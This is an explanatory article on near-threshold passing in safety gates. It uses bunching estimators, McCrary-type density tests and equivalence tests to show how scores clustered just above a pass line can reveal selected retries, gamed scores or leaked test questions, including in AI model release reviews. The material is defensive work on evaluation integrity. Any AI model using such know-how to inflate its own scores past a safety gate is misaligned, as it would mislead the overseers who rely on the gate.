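# Near-threshold passing in safety gates: what scores bunched just above a pass line show

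## What a pass line, a margin and a near pass are

In near-threshold passing, many candidates clear a test's fixed pass mark, and an unusually large share of them clear it by very little. Economists call the wider phenomenon *bunching*, in which people settle just to one side of a threshold where their incentives change. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) looks for bunching among money launderers, who have reason to keep each transaction under the amount that triggers a bank's alert. Economists had earlier studied it in taxation, insurance, fuel economy and mortgage lending.

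Scores bunched just above the pass line matter in safety testing because a narrow pass leads to release just as a wide one does, and people who rely on the release usually learn only that the candidate passed. Scores can bunch there by chance, through repeated attempts, because somebody altered them, or because the line is badly placed or used for a purpose it doesn't suit. We need a few terms to tell these causes apart.

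### Gate, cycle and attempt

A *gate* is a rule that releases a candidate, such as a batch of medicine or a new version of a program, only if its test score is on the passing side of a line. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) describes the usual setting in machine learning, where training leaves a developer with hundreds of saved versions of a model and a release review runs a fixed suite of automated checks on them to decide which may ship. Such a gate can reject a model that meets the requirement or clear one that violates it. The second error is called a *false pass*, meaning that the candidate passes although its true score is on the failing side of the line.

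*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that tested successive builds of a conversational assistant for marketing analytics. Each build answered a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 over four weeks. The gate took five measurements from the answers, including the share of tasks completed without a fault, the share of safety tests passed and the response time. If a build cleared all five lines, the decision was PROMOTE. If any measurement fell far short of its line (under 70% of the required value), the decision was ROLLBACK. A narrower failure led to HOLD, and engineers then examined the build by hand.

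A *cycle* is one round of building a candidate, testing it and deciding whether to release it. An *attempt* is one run of the test within a cycle. Maiorano's log contains 38 runs for roughly 20 releases, or nearly two attempts per cycle on average, and some of these were diagnostic runs on a shortened question bank. A log of every attempt is more informative than a log of cycles alone, because if a team fails a test twice, passes on the third run and files only the last result, the log of cycles shows one pass and no failures.

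### Pass line, margin and standard error

The *pass line*, or threshold, is the score at which the decision changes. The *passing side* is the side of the line where a score leads to release. In Maiorano's gate, the pass line for task success is 80%. Higher is better, and a build that scores exactly 80% passes. For response time, lower is better, and 95% of answers must arrive in under 15,000 milliseconds.

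The *margin* is the distance from the score to the pass line, positive on the passing side. Run 27 in the log had a task success of 91.5%, a margin of 11.5 points. Run 36 had a response time of 14,631 milliseconds, a margin of 369 milliseconds, which is positive because a response time below the line passes. A build with a task success of 78% would have a margin of minus 2 points.

Whether 11.5 points is a lot depends on how far the score could have strayed by luck. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test of a language model as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. When each question is simply right or wrong and the questions are independent, the standard error of the share answered correctly is

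SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. At a score of 80%, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and a test of 400 questions one of 2 points: four times the questions halve the error. The paper recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and without them nobody can judge a margin.

A *near pass* is a pass whose margin is small compared with the standard error. For example, a score of 81% against a pass line of 80% has a margin of 1 point. On a test of 100 questions, that is about a quarter of the standard error, so the score is a near pass. On 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the margin is two and a half times that, so the pass is fairly secure.

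Maiorano's gate produced both sorts. Run 27 used 106 questions, so its task success has a standard error of 2.7 points, and its margin was just over four standard errors. The safety line is 95%, and all eight runs on the 106-question bank scored 96.0%, a margin of one point. Only some of the questions are safety tests, but even if all 106 were, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, nearly twice the margin. Repeating the test with the same bank does not reduce this error, because it comes from which questions happen to be in the bank. The gate sends a build with a safety rate of 94% back to the engineers but lets one with 96% through.

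Measurement laboratories have long had a name for this situation, "conditional pass". ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, use it for a result that is within the limit but inside a *guard band*, the extra distance past the line that allows for measurement error. Under a rule with no guard band, which ILAC calls "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", a result exactly on the limit may have up to a 50% chance of actually being out of tolerance.

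### Tests in which the lower score passes

Tests of dangerous capability measure how well an AI model can do something harmful, such as carrying out steps of a cyberattack, so a model passes by scoring *below* the line. Suppose a test has twelve hacking tasks and the line is at eight solved. A model that solves seven tasks has a margin of one, and a model that solves two has a margin of six.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names capability levels at which a model could pose significant or severe risks without added safeguards. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment, so a model passes by staying below them. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the most serious levels to give warning before a model reaches them. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model's combined score on machine-learning research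 tasks was "substantially below" the alert threshold, which is a large positive margin in the terms used here. The model met the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but Google judged that it had not reached the capability level and released it with safeguards. Meeting a fixed score can therefore trigger a closer review without deciding whether the model is released.

Some capability thresholds are described in words rather than set as fixed scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that the company cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can compute a margin for such a threshold until someone chooses a test and a cutoff score.

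When values below the line pass, bunching appears just below it. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) finds this in Colombian public procurement, where the estimated values of contracts cluster just below legal thresholds. The frequency of contracts is flat or gently falling until about 5% below the threshold, then rises steeply and drops sharply just above it. At the threshold for small purchases, the surplus is 49,631 procurement processes.

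### Sixty invented cycles

In this fictitious example, which avoids the complications of real records, a developer has taken sixty cycles through a gate with a pass line of 80. Higher scores are better, a score of exactly 80 passes, and the record holds one final score per cycle.

```
Score   Cycles
 74       3     ###
 75       3     ###
 76       4     ####
 77       4     ####
 78       2     ##
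 79       1     #
----------------------------- pass line
 80      11     ###########
 81       8     ########
 82       5     #####
 83       5     #####
 84       4     ####
 85       4     ####
 86       3     ###
 87       3     ###
```

Forty-three cycles passed and seventeen fell short, so the gate does stop candidates. The tallest bar, at the pass line of 80, is eleven times as high as the shortest, at 79. Nineteen of the 43 passes scored 80 or 81, a margin of one point or none, while only 3 cycles scored 78 or 79. The bars hardly change from one score to the next except near the line, where there is a surplus of passes next to a gap just below it.

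The gap is harder to explain than the surplus. Many candidates might have true scores close to 80 without any manipulation, especially if the developer builds each one to meet the requirement and then stops. But suppose the test has 400 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. A candidate whose true score is 80 would then come out at 79 about as often as at 81, so such candidates would land on both sides of the line. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a guide to methods that compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain that when nobody can control a score precisely, chance should place roughly equal numbers on the two sides. They read a hypothetical histogram with the same gap as a sign that scores have moved upward across the line. A formal test for a break at the line is needed to judge whether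 sixty cycles are enough to exclude luck.

The record doesn't show how each score came about. A final score of 80 may come from a first attempt or a fifth, and someone may have corrected it after the test.

### From the histogram to the threshold

Inferring from such a histogram that the gate is faulty takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *More results lie just past the line than ordinary variation produces.* This needs a comparison of the counts near the line with an expected distribution, estimated from scores far enough away that the line cannot have influenced them.
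2. *The excess comes from selection or gaming in response to the line.* This needs records of the process, showing whether people chose which attempts, versions or stopping points counted (*selection*) or raised the recorded score without a matching rise in what the test should measure (*gaming*).
3. *That response is due to how the developer or regulator set the line, or to how they use it.* This needs a contrast, for instance an excess that follows the line when the line moves, or one that shrinks when the rules on retries change.
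4. *So these passes give less assurance than the gate promises.* This needs an independent check on the candidates that passed narrowly, such as a fresh test, showing more false passes than the gate is supposed to allow.

Even the first step requires more than a series of near passes. In Maiorano's log, the safety rate was between 96% and 100% in all 38 runs, never far above its pass line of 95%. But the rate was identical in every run on a bank of the same size, and there were only eight sizes, so the log contains far fewer than 38 separate results. The line is also close to the system's usual score, which is enough to make near passes routine. The task-success line, by contrast, is 12 to 15 points below the usual level before the study, and no near passes occurred there.

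A histogram of scores does not show who caused a jump at the cutoff. *Vocational Training Programs and Youth Labor Market Outcomes* (2020) found a jump in applicants' scores at the admission cutoff of a training programme in Nepal. The applicants probably did not cause it, since they would have needed access to the ranking form after selection was over and the cutoff was settled. The training providers may have had the opportunity to manipulate scores, and the study could not rule out that they did. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore first ask whether there is a formal way to appeal a score, how often appeals succeed and for whom. They add that the absence of a formal route does not rule out an informal one.

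The third step is the easiest to skip. Any line with consequences gives somebody a reason to respond to it, so proof of gaming doesn't prove that the line is wrong. The fault may lie with the person who cheated or with weak supervision. Some responses are also proper. *Discretion at the Margin* counts a surplus of processes at the small-purchase threshold, and 12,561 of them have a value exactly equal to the threshold, which Colombian law allows.

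On the fourth step, a lifted score is not always false. *Assessments in Education* (2022) summarizes a Swedish study in which the pupils whose scores rose were mainly those who had done worse than their earlier results predicted, and some of them may have had a bad day. The same review reports that markers of New York's Regents exams pushed students over important cutoffs, and that some of those students did not complete advanced courses as a result. The step also assumes that passing the gate guarantees something definite. Pollanen points out that the common rule that every test must pass does not establish how far anyone can trust a model that passes, because that depends on the candidates as well as the tests. If a pool holds 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, a good candidate must be about ten thousand times as likely as a flawed one to pass the gate for 99% of the releases to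 be sound.

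## Clustering and bunching: how many near passes are too many

No fixed number of near passes is too many, because the expected number depends on how good the candidates are and how precisely the test measures them. Suppose every candidate in the sixty-cycle example had a true score of exactly 80, on a test with a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone would put about 22 of the sixty cycles at 80 or 81, more than the 19 in the invented record. It would also put about 18 at 78 or 79, where the record has 3. A count of near passes therefore means little until someone compares it with the near failures and with the scores further away.

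### Three innocent patterns

If the candidates' true quality is centred near the line, as when developers build to the requirement and then stop, the histogram has a smooth hump. The bars rise gradually towards the line and fall gradually beyond it, with no step between the last failing score and the first passing one. Comparing the bars immediately on either side of the line shows whether there is a step. If the line has ever moved, comparing the histograms from before and after also helps, since a hump that reflects true quality stays in the same place, at least until developers start building to the new requirement.

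Rounding can produce a spike at the pass line, but it also produces spikes at other round numbers. Because pass lines are usually round numbers, rounding is easy to mistake for a response to the line. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, addresses this problem in Pakistan's income-tax returns, where the tax thresholds are round numbers and taxpayers, mainly the self-employed, tend to report round incomes. The returns pile up at multiples of 1,000 rupees and more strongly at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000. Some taxpayers round their monthly income instead, which creates further spikes at twelve times a round number. Waseem measures the spikes at similar round numbers that are not thresholds, and attributes to the tax only the amount by which the spike at the threshold exceeds them.

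The position of the missing scores also helps to identify rounding. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found that hourly wages in administrative records bunch at round numbers, with the missing wages spread symmetrically around them. Rounding scores to the nearest ten also takes them from both sides, whereas somebody who wants a pass has a reason only to raise scores from below. The sixty cycles don't look like rounding on either check. The scores 75 and 85 have no more cycles than 74 and 84, and 81 has 8 cycles, although rounding to the nearest ten would have left it with none. However, the range contains only one multiple of ten, so nobody can check for similar spikes at 70 and 90.

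A test with few possible scores produces a histogram with tall bars and empty spaces between them. On a test of 20 questions, scores move in steps of 5 points, so a candidate can score 75 or 80 but not 79. If the pass line is 80, a candidate whose true score is 80 has about a 22% chance of landing exactly on it. Plotted in one-point bars, such results show a spike at 80 beside an empty 79. This looks like strong evidence of manipulation, but it isn't, because the 5-point steps produce the same pattern without any. To avoid this mistake, an analyst can list the scores that the test can produce and give each one its own bar, so that 80 is compared with 75 and 85.

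A histogram that combines tests of different lengths needs more care, because it can spike at scores that more of the test lengths can produce. Banks of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 questions can all give exactly 80%, but exactly 79% requires 100 questions or a multiple of 100. Recording the number of correct answers and the number of questions, as well as the percentage, lets a reviewer identify these spikes.

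### A false alarm in economics journals

Coarse numbers have misled researchers looking for manipulation in published research. By convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error, and authors have reason to want their results to reach that threshold. In 2020, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes reported signs of *p-hacking*, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. The signs were clearest in difference-in-difference studies, which compare the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't, and in instrumental-variable studies, which estimate the effect of a cause using only the variation in it that comes from an outside source.

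Rounding can create a spike just above 1.96. If an article prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2, although the unrounded figures could give anything from 1 to 5. Articles that print so few digits produce many whole-number ratios, and a ratio of 2 is just high enough to count as significant.

Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Methods Matter*, adjusted for these rounding errors by leaving out coarsely rounded results. Earlier researchers had filled in the missing digits at random, and Kranz and Pütz compared the two approaches on simulated data. After the adjustment, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% line vanished for difference-in-difference studies but remained for instrumental-variable studies. The results at the 1% and 10% lines changed little.

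Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022), in a reply also called *Methods Matter*, accepted that the bunching for difference-in-difference studies was smaller at 5% after the adjustment, and described this as their "shakiest finding", but added that it was larger at 10%. Rounding accounted for one of the original results, and most of the others held. A safety gate can be checked in a similar way by leaving out the shortest tests and seeing whether the spike at the pass line remains.

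### Excess and missing mass in the sixty cycles

Once the innocent patterns look unlikely, we can estimate how many cycles the line has displaced. The simplest method uses the counts at scores a little way from the line to estimate what the counts next to it should have been. In the sixty cycles, the scores 76, 77, 83 and 84 have 4, 4, 5 and 4 cycles, an average of 4.25, so two neighbouring scores should together have about 8.5.

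| Scores | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78–79 (just short of the line) | 3 | 8.5 | −5.5 |
| 80–81 (just past the line) | 19 | 8.5 | +10.5 |

The *excess mass* is 10.5 cycles and the *missing mass* is 5.5. They would be equal if the only change were candidates moving from 78 or 79 to 80 or 81. The 5-cycle difference has two possible explanations.

The other 5 cycles may have come from further below. If so, the bars at 74 to 77 should also be too short. At 4.25 cycles per score, they should hold 17 cycles, but they hold 14. That accounts for 3 of the 5. The remaining 2 could have come from scores below 74, where the record has no cycles.

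Alternatively, the flat expectation may be wrong. The four scores from 78 to 81 have a total of 22 cycles, while a flat line predicts only 17. If the candidates' true quality forms a gentle hump around the pass line, with 5.5 cycles expected at each of these scores, then 11 are expected on each side, and the excess above the line and the missing mass below it are both 8. Such a hump is not suspicious in itself, but it makes the gap below the line larger, because more cycles would be expected there.

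The estimates also depend on the choice of comparison bars. Using all ten scores outside 78–81 lowers the expectation to 3.8 per score, raises the excess to 11.4 and reduces the missing mass to 4.6. The excess is therefore about 8 to 11 cycles under any of these assumptions, and anyone who reports a single figure should say which assumption they used. A missing mass larger than the excess would point to a different problem, which is that some failing cycles were never recorded.

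### The general estimator

Economists use a more careful version of the same calculation. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied it to Danish tax records from 1994 to 2001. Above a certain income, Danes paid a top tax that cut what they kept of each extra krone by about 30%, which gave them a reason to stay at or below the cutoff. About 6.8 million wage earner records were within 50,000 kroner of the cutoff.

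1. Subtract the cutoff from each income and count the people in each bin of 1,000 kroner.
2. Leave out a window around the cutoff, here 7,500 kroner on each side, where the cutoff may have influenced incomes.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins. Chetty and colleagues use a seventh-degree polynomial, which can bend several times.
4. Extend the curve across the window and add up the differences between the actual count C and the expected count Ĉ in each bin: B = Σ (C − Ĉ).
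5. Raise the curve on the side that the extra people came from, until the total under it equals the actual number of people. This changes B, so repeat the fit until B settles.
6. Divide by the average height of the curve inside the window: b = B / (average Ĉ).
7. Estimate the error with a *bootstrap*. Draw at random from the gaps between the actual and fitted counts, use them to make a new set of counts, and run the calculation again. After many repetitions, the spread of the results is the standard error of b.

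For all wage earners, b was 0.81 with a standard error of 0.05, so the excess equalled 81% of the people expected in one average bin. For teachers b was 3.54, while military staff showed no significant excess. The estimate for all wage earners hardly changed with a different window or polynomial. At a lower cutoff, where people lost only about 10% of what they kept, b was 0.06 and shrank towards zero as the polynomial became more flexible. A reviewer can vary the curve as a rough test, since an excess that depends on one particular curve is weak evidence.

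The Danish formula needs two changes before it suits a gate. It adds up the differences across the whole window, so in the sixty cycles it would subtract the gap at 78–79 from the surplus at 80–81 and give an excess of only 5. Economists would call the Danish cutoff a *kink*, because the higher rate applies only to income above it and going slightly over loses nobody much. A gate is more like a *notch*, where crossing the line changes the whole outcome at once. Pakistan's income tax had notches, and at one of them, earning one rupee more than 500,000 added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax.

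*Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, by Waseem and Henrik Kleven, adapts the method to notches by counting the two sides of the threshold separately. Excess mass appears on the low-tax side and missing mass on the high-tax side. The excess is usually sharp, so they set that edge of the window by eye. The missing mass is more spread out, so they start with a narrow window on that side and widen it in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess. For a quality test the directions are reversed, and the window grows downwards from the pass line into the failing scores.

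The other change is to the standard error. Chetty and colleagues had records for the whole population, so their standard error reflects how well the polynomial fits and excludes sampling variation. With sixty cycles, sampling variation matters far more, and the four comparison bars happen to be so similar that their method would give a misleadingly small error. A better method is to draw sixty cycles at random with replacement and redo the calculation, repeating this many times. This gives a standard error of about 4.6 for the excess of 10.5 and about 2.6 for the missing mass of 5.5. Each figure is a little over two standard errors from zero, which is suggestive for a record this small but far less certain than the Danish result.

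Even those errors assume that the cycles are independent, but successive versions of one system often depend on each other. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, studied data in which the same households or charities appear year after year. In his simulations with household incomes, the standard methods too often found bunching where there was none, and in real data on charities they overestimated it. If ten of the nineteen near passes came from small revisions of one model, they would carry much less information than ten from separate candidates.

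### The dispute over the expected distribution

The estimator depends on a curve that nobody can observe, because the line has already influenced the scores next to it. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that this defeats the main purpose for which economists use it. They want to know the *elasticity* of taxable income, the percentage by which income changes when the share that people keep of each extra dollar changes by 1%. The amount of bunching depends on this elasticity and on how many people would have been near the threshold anyway. In symbols, the share of people at a threshold K is

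P = ∫ f(z) dz, from z = K to z = K + Δ

where f is the distribution of incomes without the threshold and Δ is the furthest distance from which people move to it. The data give P, while both f and Δ are unknown, and one equation cannot settle two unknowns. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) likewise makes the amount of bunching depend on both the elasticity and an unobserved distribution.

The same ambiguity affects a gate. Suppose the pass line is 80 and there is an excess of ten cycles just above it. The developer could have lifted every candidate from 78 and 79, if five would otherwise have had each score, or only those from 79, if ten would otherwise have scored that.

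Blomquist and colleagues prove that any positive elasticity fits the observed incomes if the hidden part of the distribution has the right shape. Extending a polynomial across the window is one guess at that shape, and they call it extrapolation. To show how much the estimate depends on the guess, they used American tax returns from the 1960s, at the income where married couples first paid tax. As the window widened from 1,000 to 4,000 dollars on each side, the polynomial method's estimate rose from 0.156 to 0.454. They also calculated the range of elasticities possible if the hidden density stays between its values at the two edges of the window. That range was 0.036 to 0.144 with the narrow window and 0 to 1.516 with the wide one.

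Emmanuel Saez, who introduced the method in 2010, replies that a straight line should be adequate when the threshold creates only a small incentive, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this is circular, because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity that the researcher is trying to find. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) supports them on this point. Even if the hidden distribution is smooth, a different elasticity combined with a different smooth distribution can produce exactly the same spike and the same observed data on both sides of it.

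*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) calculates upper and lower bounds for the average response rather than a single estimate, assuming a limit on how much the hidden distribution can curve. It proposes checking that assumption against a reference distribution, such as incomes before a reform moved the threshold or incomes in a place that has no threshold. Moore instead uses bunching to answer a narrower set of policy questions that don't require the elasticity.

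The objection is less damaging for a gate than for tax policy, because a tax forecaster needs the size of the response, while a reviewer of a gate first needs to know whether there was one. Blomquist and colleagues accept that if preferences vary continuously, a positive share of people exactly at a kink shows that people respond. If neither response nor luck affected the sixty cycles, the candidates' quality alone would have to produce 4 cycles at 77, only 1 at 79 and then 11 at 80, which no smooth population does. The figure of 10.5 displaced cycles is much less certain, because it changes with the assumed curve.

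A reference distribution would improve both conclusions. The Danish records contain one because the top-tax cutoff moved every year. Between 1997 and 2001, the excess moved with the cutoff rather than with inflation or average wage growth. If a gate's pass line has never moved, the best substitute is scores on the same test from runs where no release was at stake.

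## Statistical tests for a break at the line

Testing for a break requires fewer assumptions than estimating how many cycles the line has displaced. We need to assume only that, without the line, the frequency of scores would change gradually, so scores just short of the line and just past it should be about equally common.

### Counting the two sides

The simplest test is an exact binomial test on counts. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2019) lists it among the available methods as a test for finite samples.

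1. Choose a narrow window with the same number of possible scores on each side of the line.
2. Count the scores in the window (N) and the passes among them (k).
3. Calculate how often N fair coin tosses would give at least k heads: p = Σ C(N, i) / 2^N, from i = k to i = N.

In the sixty cycles, 22 scores fall in the window from 78 to 81, and 19 of them passed. If a score in the window were equally likely to fall on either side of the line, the probability of 19 or more passes would be (1,540 + 231 + 22 + 1) / 4,194,304, or about 0.0004, which is about once in 2,300 records. The calculation is one-sided because a developer has a reason to raise scores and none to lower them. If either direction is plausible, the probability doubles.

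Equal odds are a poor assumption when the histogram slopes steeply through the line. If the candidates' scores centred on 84 with a standard deviation of 3, about 73% of the scores between 78 and 81 would be passes without any response to the line. The probability of 19 or more passes out of 22 would then be 0.11. The histogram of the sixty cycles doesn't have this shape, since its bars at 76 and 77 are about as tall as those at 83 and 84. Even if two thirds of the scores in the window were expected to be passes, the probability of 19 or more would be only 0.035.

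The test also treats each score as an independent coin toss. If the 22 scores came from revisions of only eight candidates, six of which passed, the correct calculation would use 6 of 8. The probability of six or more passes in eight tosses is 0.145, which is too high to count as evidence of a break, although the share of passes is still 75%.

A test on counts this small rarely detects a break even when there is one. The table gives the chance of a p-value below the usual 5% limit when scores just past the line are really 1.5 or 3 times as common as scores just short of it.

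| Scores in the window | Passes needed | Chance of detection, 1.5 times | Chance of detection, 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 11% | 37% |
| 22 | 16 | 16% | 70% |
| 150 | 86 | 77% | nearly 100% |

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a break that exists. With a few dozen cycles, a test can reliably detect only a very large break. In the sixty cycles, passes in the window outnumber failures by more than six to one.

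### McCrary's density test

A count ignores the scores outside the window and cannot correct for a slope. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test that uses those scores and corrects for the slope. He designed it to protect studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, because the comparison is unfair if some of them chose their side. The test appeared in a journal in 2008 and is still the standard one.

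1. Draw a fine histogram in which no bar straddles the line. McCrary suggests a bar width of 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n their number.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the heights of the bars within a distance h of the cutoff, giving the nearest bars the most weight. The distance h is the *bandwidth*.
3. Extend each fitted line to the cutoff. The heights there, f₋ from the failing side and f₊ from the passing side, estimate the *density*, meaning how thickly the scores lie.
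4. Take the difference of the logarithms, θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋, which is zero when there is no break.
5. Divide θ by its standard error, √( (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh) ). A ratio beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. The estimate of θ was −0.060 (standard error 0.108) in 16,917 contested elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody should have been able to fine-tune the result. It was 0.521 (standard error 0.079) in 35,052 roll-call votes inside the House, where members can bargain and see how their colleagues vote. Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

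Party leaders can produce the roll-call result without anyone miscounting votes, by holding back bills they expect to lose. A break at a gate may likewise come from the choice of which candidates to submit.

The choice of bandwidth matters more than the width of the bars. A wide bandwidth uses more scores but may smooth away a real feature or mistake a curve for a jump, while a narrow one leaves few scores to work with. McCrary gives an automatic rule and suggests halving its answer for testing, but prefers to choose by eye with the rule as a guide. For the roll-call votes the rule gave 0.114 and he used 0.03. An analyst with that much freedom should report the results for several bandwidths, as here for the sixty cycles with bars one point wide:

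| Bandwidth (points) | f₊ / f₋ | θ | Standard error | θ / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.80 | 1.21 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.34 | 0.90 | 2.58 |

The break is significant at two of the three bandwidths and falls just short of significance at the narrowest. The estimated size of the jump ranges from tenfold to thirty-fourfold, so it is almost useless. McCrary's method also needs a bandwidth of more than about ten bars to keep the bar width from affecting the result. With whole-number scores, that is about ten points on each side of the line, but the record has only six failing scores and eight passing ones.

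### The local-polynomial test

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, removed the need for a histogram. Their method starts from the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives for each score the share of all scores at or below it. Where scores are common the curve climbs steeply, so its slope at any point is the density. The software fits a smooth curve to each side near the line, reads off the two slopes at the line and calculates

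T = (f₊ − f₋) / SE(f₊ − f₋)

A positive T means scores are denser just above the line than just below it, and T is again significant above 1.96 or below −1.96. On a test where lower scores pass, a negative T is suspicious.

The software chooses the bandwidth expected to minimize the squared error of the density estimates. That bandwidth is too wide for testing because it leaves a bias that can look like a break. In simulations with 1,000 smoothly distributed scores, the uncorrected test at the theoretically best bandwidth reported a break more than 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The default therefore picks the bandwidth for a quadratic curve and runs the test with a cubic, which brings the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

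The correction can change the conclusion. For 1,390 elections to the US Senate, the uncorrected T was −1.65 (p = 0.099) and the corrected T was −0.88 (p = 0.38). Cattaneo and colleagues also checked a case where manipulation was hardly possible, using the poverty index that decided which 300 American counties received help in applying for Head Start, a preschool programme. The government calculated the index in 1965 from the 1960 census, too late for a county to adjust its figures. Six versions of the test gave p-values from 0.18 to 0.98. None found a break, but the range is a reason to distrust any single run.

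The correction reduces the test's power. Few safety gates will ever have 1,000 cycles, and even with 1,000 scores, the default test detected a true upward jump of 50% at the line only about 20% of the time.

### Tests for whole-number scores

Both density tests are designed for a continuous score. Brigham Frandsen published a test for whole-number scores in 2017, in a study of union elections. The test uses only the histogram bar at the pass line and the bars on either side. If the histogram is nearly straight across those three scores, the middle bar should hold about a third of their total. The analyst decides beforehand how much curvature to allow.

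Of the sixty cycles, 1 scored 79, 11 scored 80 and 8 scored 81. If we allow no curvature, the expected number at 80 is 6.7, and the one-sided probability of 11 or more out of 20 is about 0.04. This is much weaker evidence than the binomial result. The surplus extends to 81, which raises the number expected at 80, so the test suits gates where the extra passes land exactly on the line.

Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, argue that whole-number scores should be tested for symmetry around the line, since a distribution of separate bars has no continuity to test. Under *Benford's law*, which describes many natural collections of numbers, a number's first digit is j with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/j), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Fraud investigators use the law to find invented figures. Cerqueti and Ventura use its nine probabilities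 only as a template and don't require the scores to obey it.

1. On each side of the line, mark off nine sections moving outwards, so that the nearest holds 30.1% of that side's scores, the next 17.6%, and so on to 4.6%.
2. Keep only the nearest section on each side and divide it again in the same way. Repeat this until the shares no longer fit the template closely, and use the last good fit as the window.
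3. Reflect the section boundaries from each side onto the other and compare the shares there with the template. An average gap below 0.006 on both sides counts as symmetry.

In the simulation, Cerqueti and Ventura drew 1,000 sets of perfectly symmetric scores and examined each over a deliberately lopsided window. As they had predicted, the measure for the right side indicated asymmetry in 95.3% of the sets, and the measure for the left side indicated symmetry in 99.4%. A McCrary-type test on a similarly lopsided window found no significant break (p = 0.85).

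They conclude that their test catches what the older one misses. But nobody had manipulated the simulated scores, and the asymmetry came from the window, so the McCrary-type test was right to find no break. The simulation doesn't measure how often the new test would catch scores that somebody had raised over a line. The same doubt applies to their two real examples, Turkish local elections and Colombian student aid, where earlier tests had found no break and theirs found asymmetry. Any histogram that slopes through the line is asymmetric around it, including the histogram for a gate whose candidates are mostly good.

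Cerqueti and Ventura acknowledge that the average gap tends to shrink as the number of scores grows, and that nobody has yet settled which values should count as a rejection. The method also excludes data with very few distinct values. The sixty cycles have six different failing scores, too few to fill nine sections. For now, the test is at most a supplement for gates with long records and finely graded scores.

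### Manipulation that leaves no break

McCrary describes teachers marking an exam that decides who must attend summer school. They fail some pupils who had just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed. The histogram stays smooth even though the teachers chose who is on each side of the pass line. McCrary therefore expected the test to work when all manipulation moves scores in the same direction.

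*Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that this condition is not quite right. Some students may raise their scores to just above the pass line, while others raise theirs to just below it, so that they can retake the exam but avoid the penalty for falling below a lower line. Although all of them have raised their scores, the piles on either side of the pass line can cancel out, leaving no break at the line. A gate with an automatic rollback line just below its pass line could produce the same pattern.

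Their replacement is a *one-sided* condition, which requires that everyone who can place a score precisely, or who decides to change it because of the side it fell on, aims for the same side. Under this condition and some technical assumptions, the density is continuous at the line if and only if there is no such manipulation. Most gates probably come close to meeting this condition, because developers want their candidates to pass.

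Imprecise manipulation is a more serious gap for safety testing. Ishihara and Sawada show that it does no harm to a researcher comparing the two sides of a cutoff, since it leaves similar cases on both, but it can do great harm to a gate. Suppose the test questions have leaked and every candidate gains about five points. A candidate with a true score of 76 will typically record 81 and pass, while the whole histogram shifts right and stays smooth at the line. Tests for a break cannot detect this shift, so finding it requires a new test with different questions.

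### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above 5% means that the data are compatible with no break, but they may be just as compatible with a large one, and with few cycles they usually are. Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* that the usual practice rewards imprecision, because a researcher who wants to report no manipulation has a better chance with less data. The same is true of a developer who wants to show that its gate was not manipulated.

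His remedy is an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The analyst must show that any break is too small to matter.

1. Choose the largest ratio of densities at the line that would be negligible, ε. A value of 1.5 tolerates a 50% jump upwards or a 33.3% drop.
2. Take θ and its standard error from McCrary's test and calculate the interval from θ − 1.645 SE to θ + 1.645 SE.
3. Conclude that any break is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −ln ε and +ln ε. For ε = 1.5, these limits are −0.405 and 0.405.

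McCrary's data on House elections meet this standard. The interval runs from −0.238 to 0.118, which corresponds to a density ratio between 0.79 and 1.12. We can therefore say that any break was small, not just that McCrary failed to find one.

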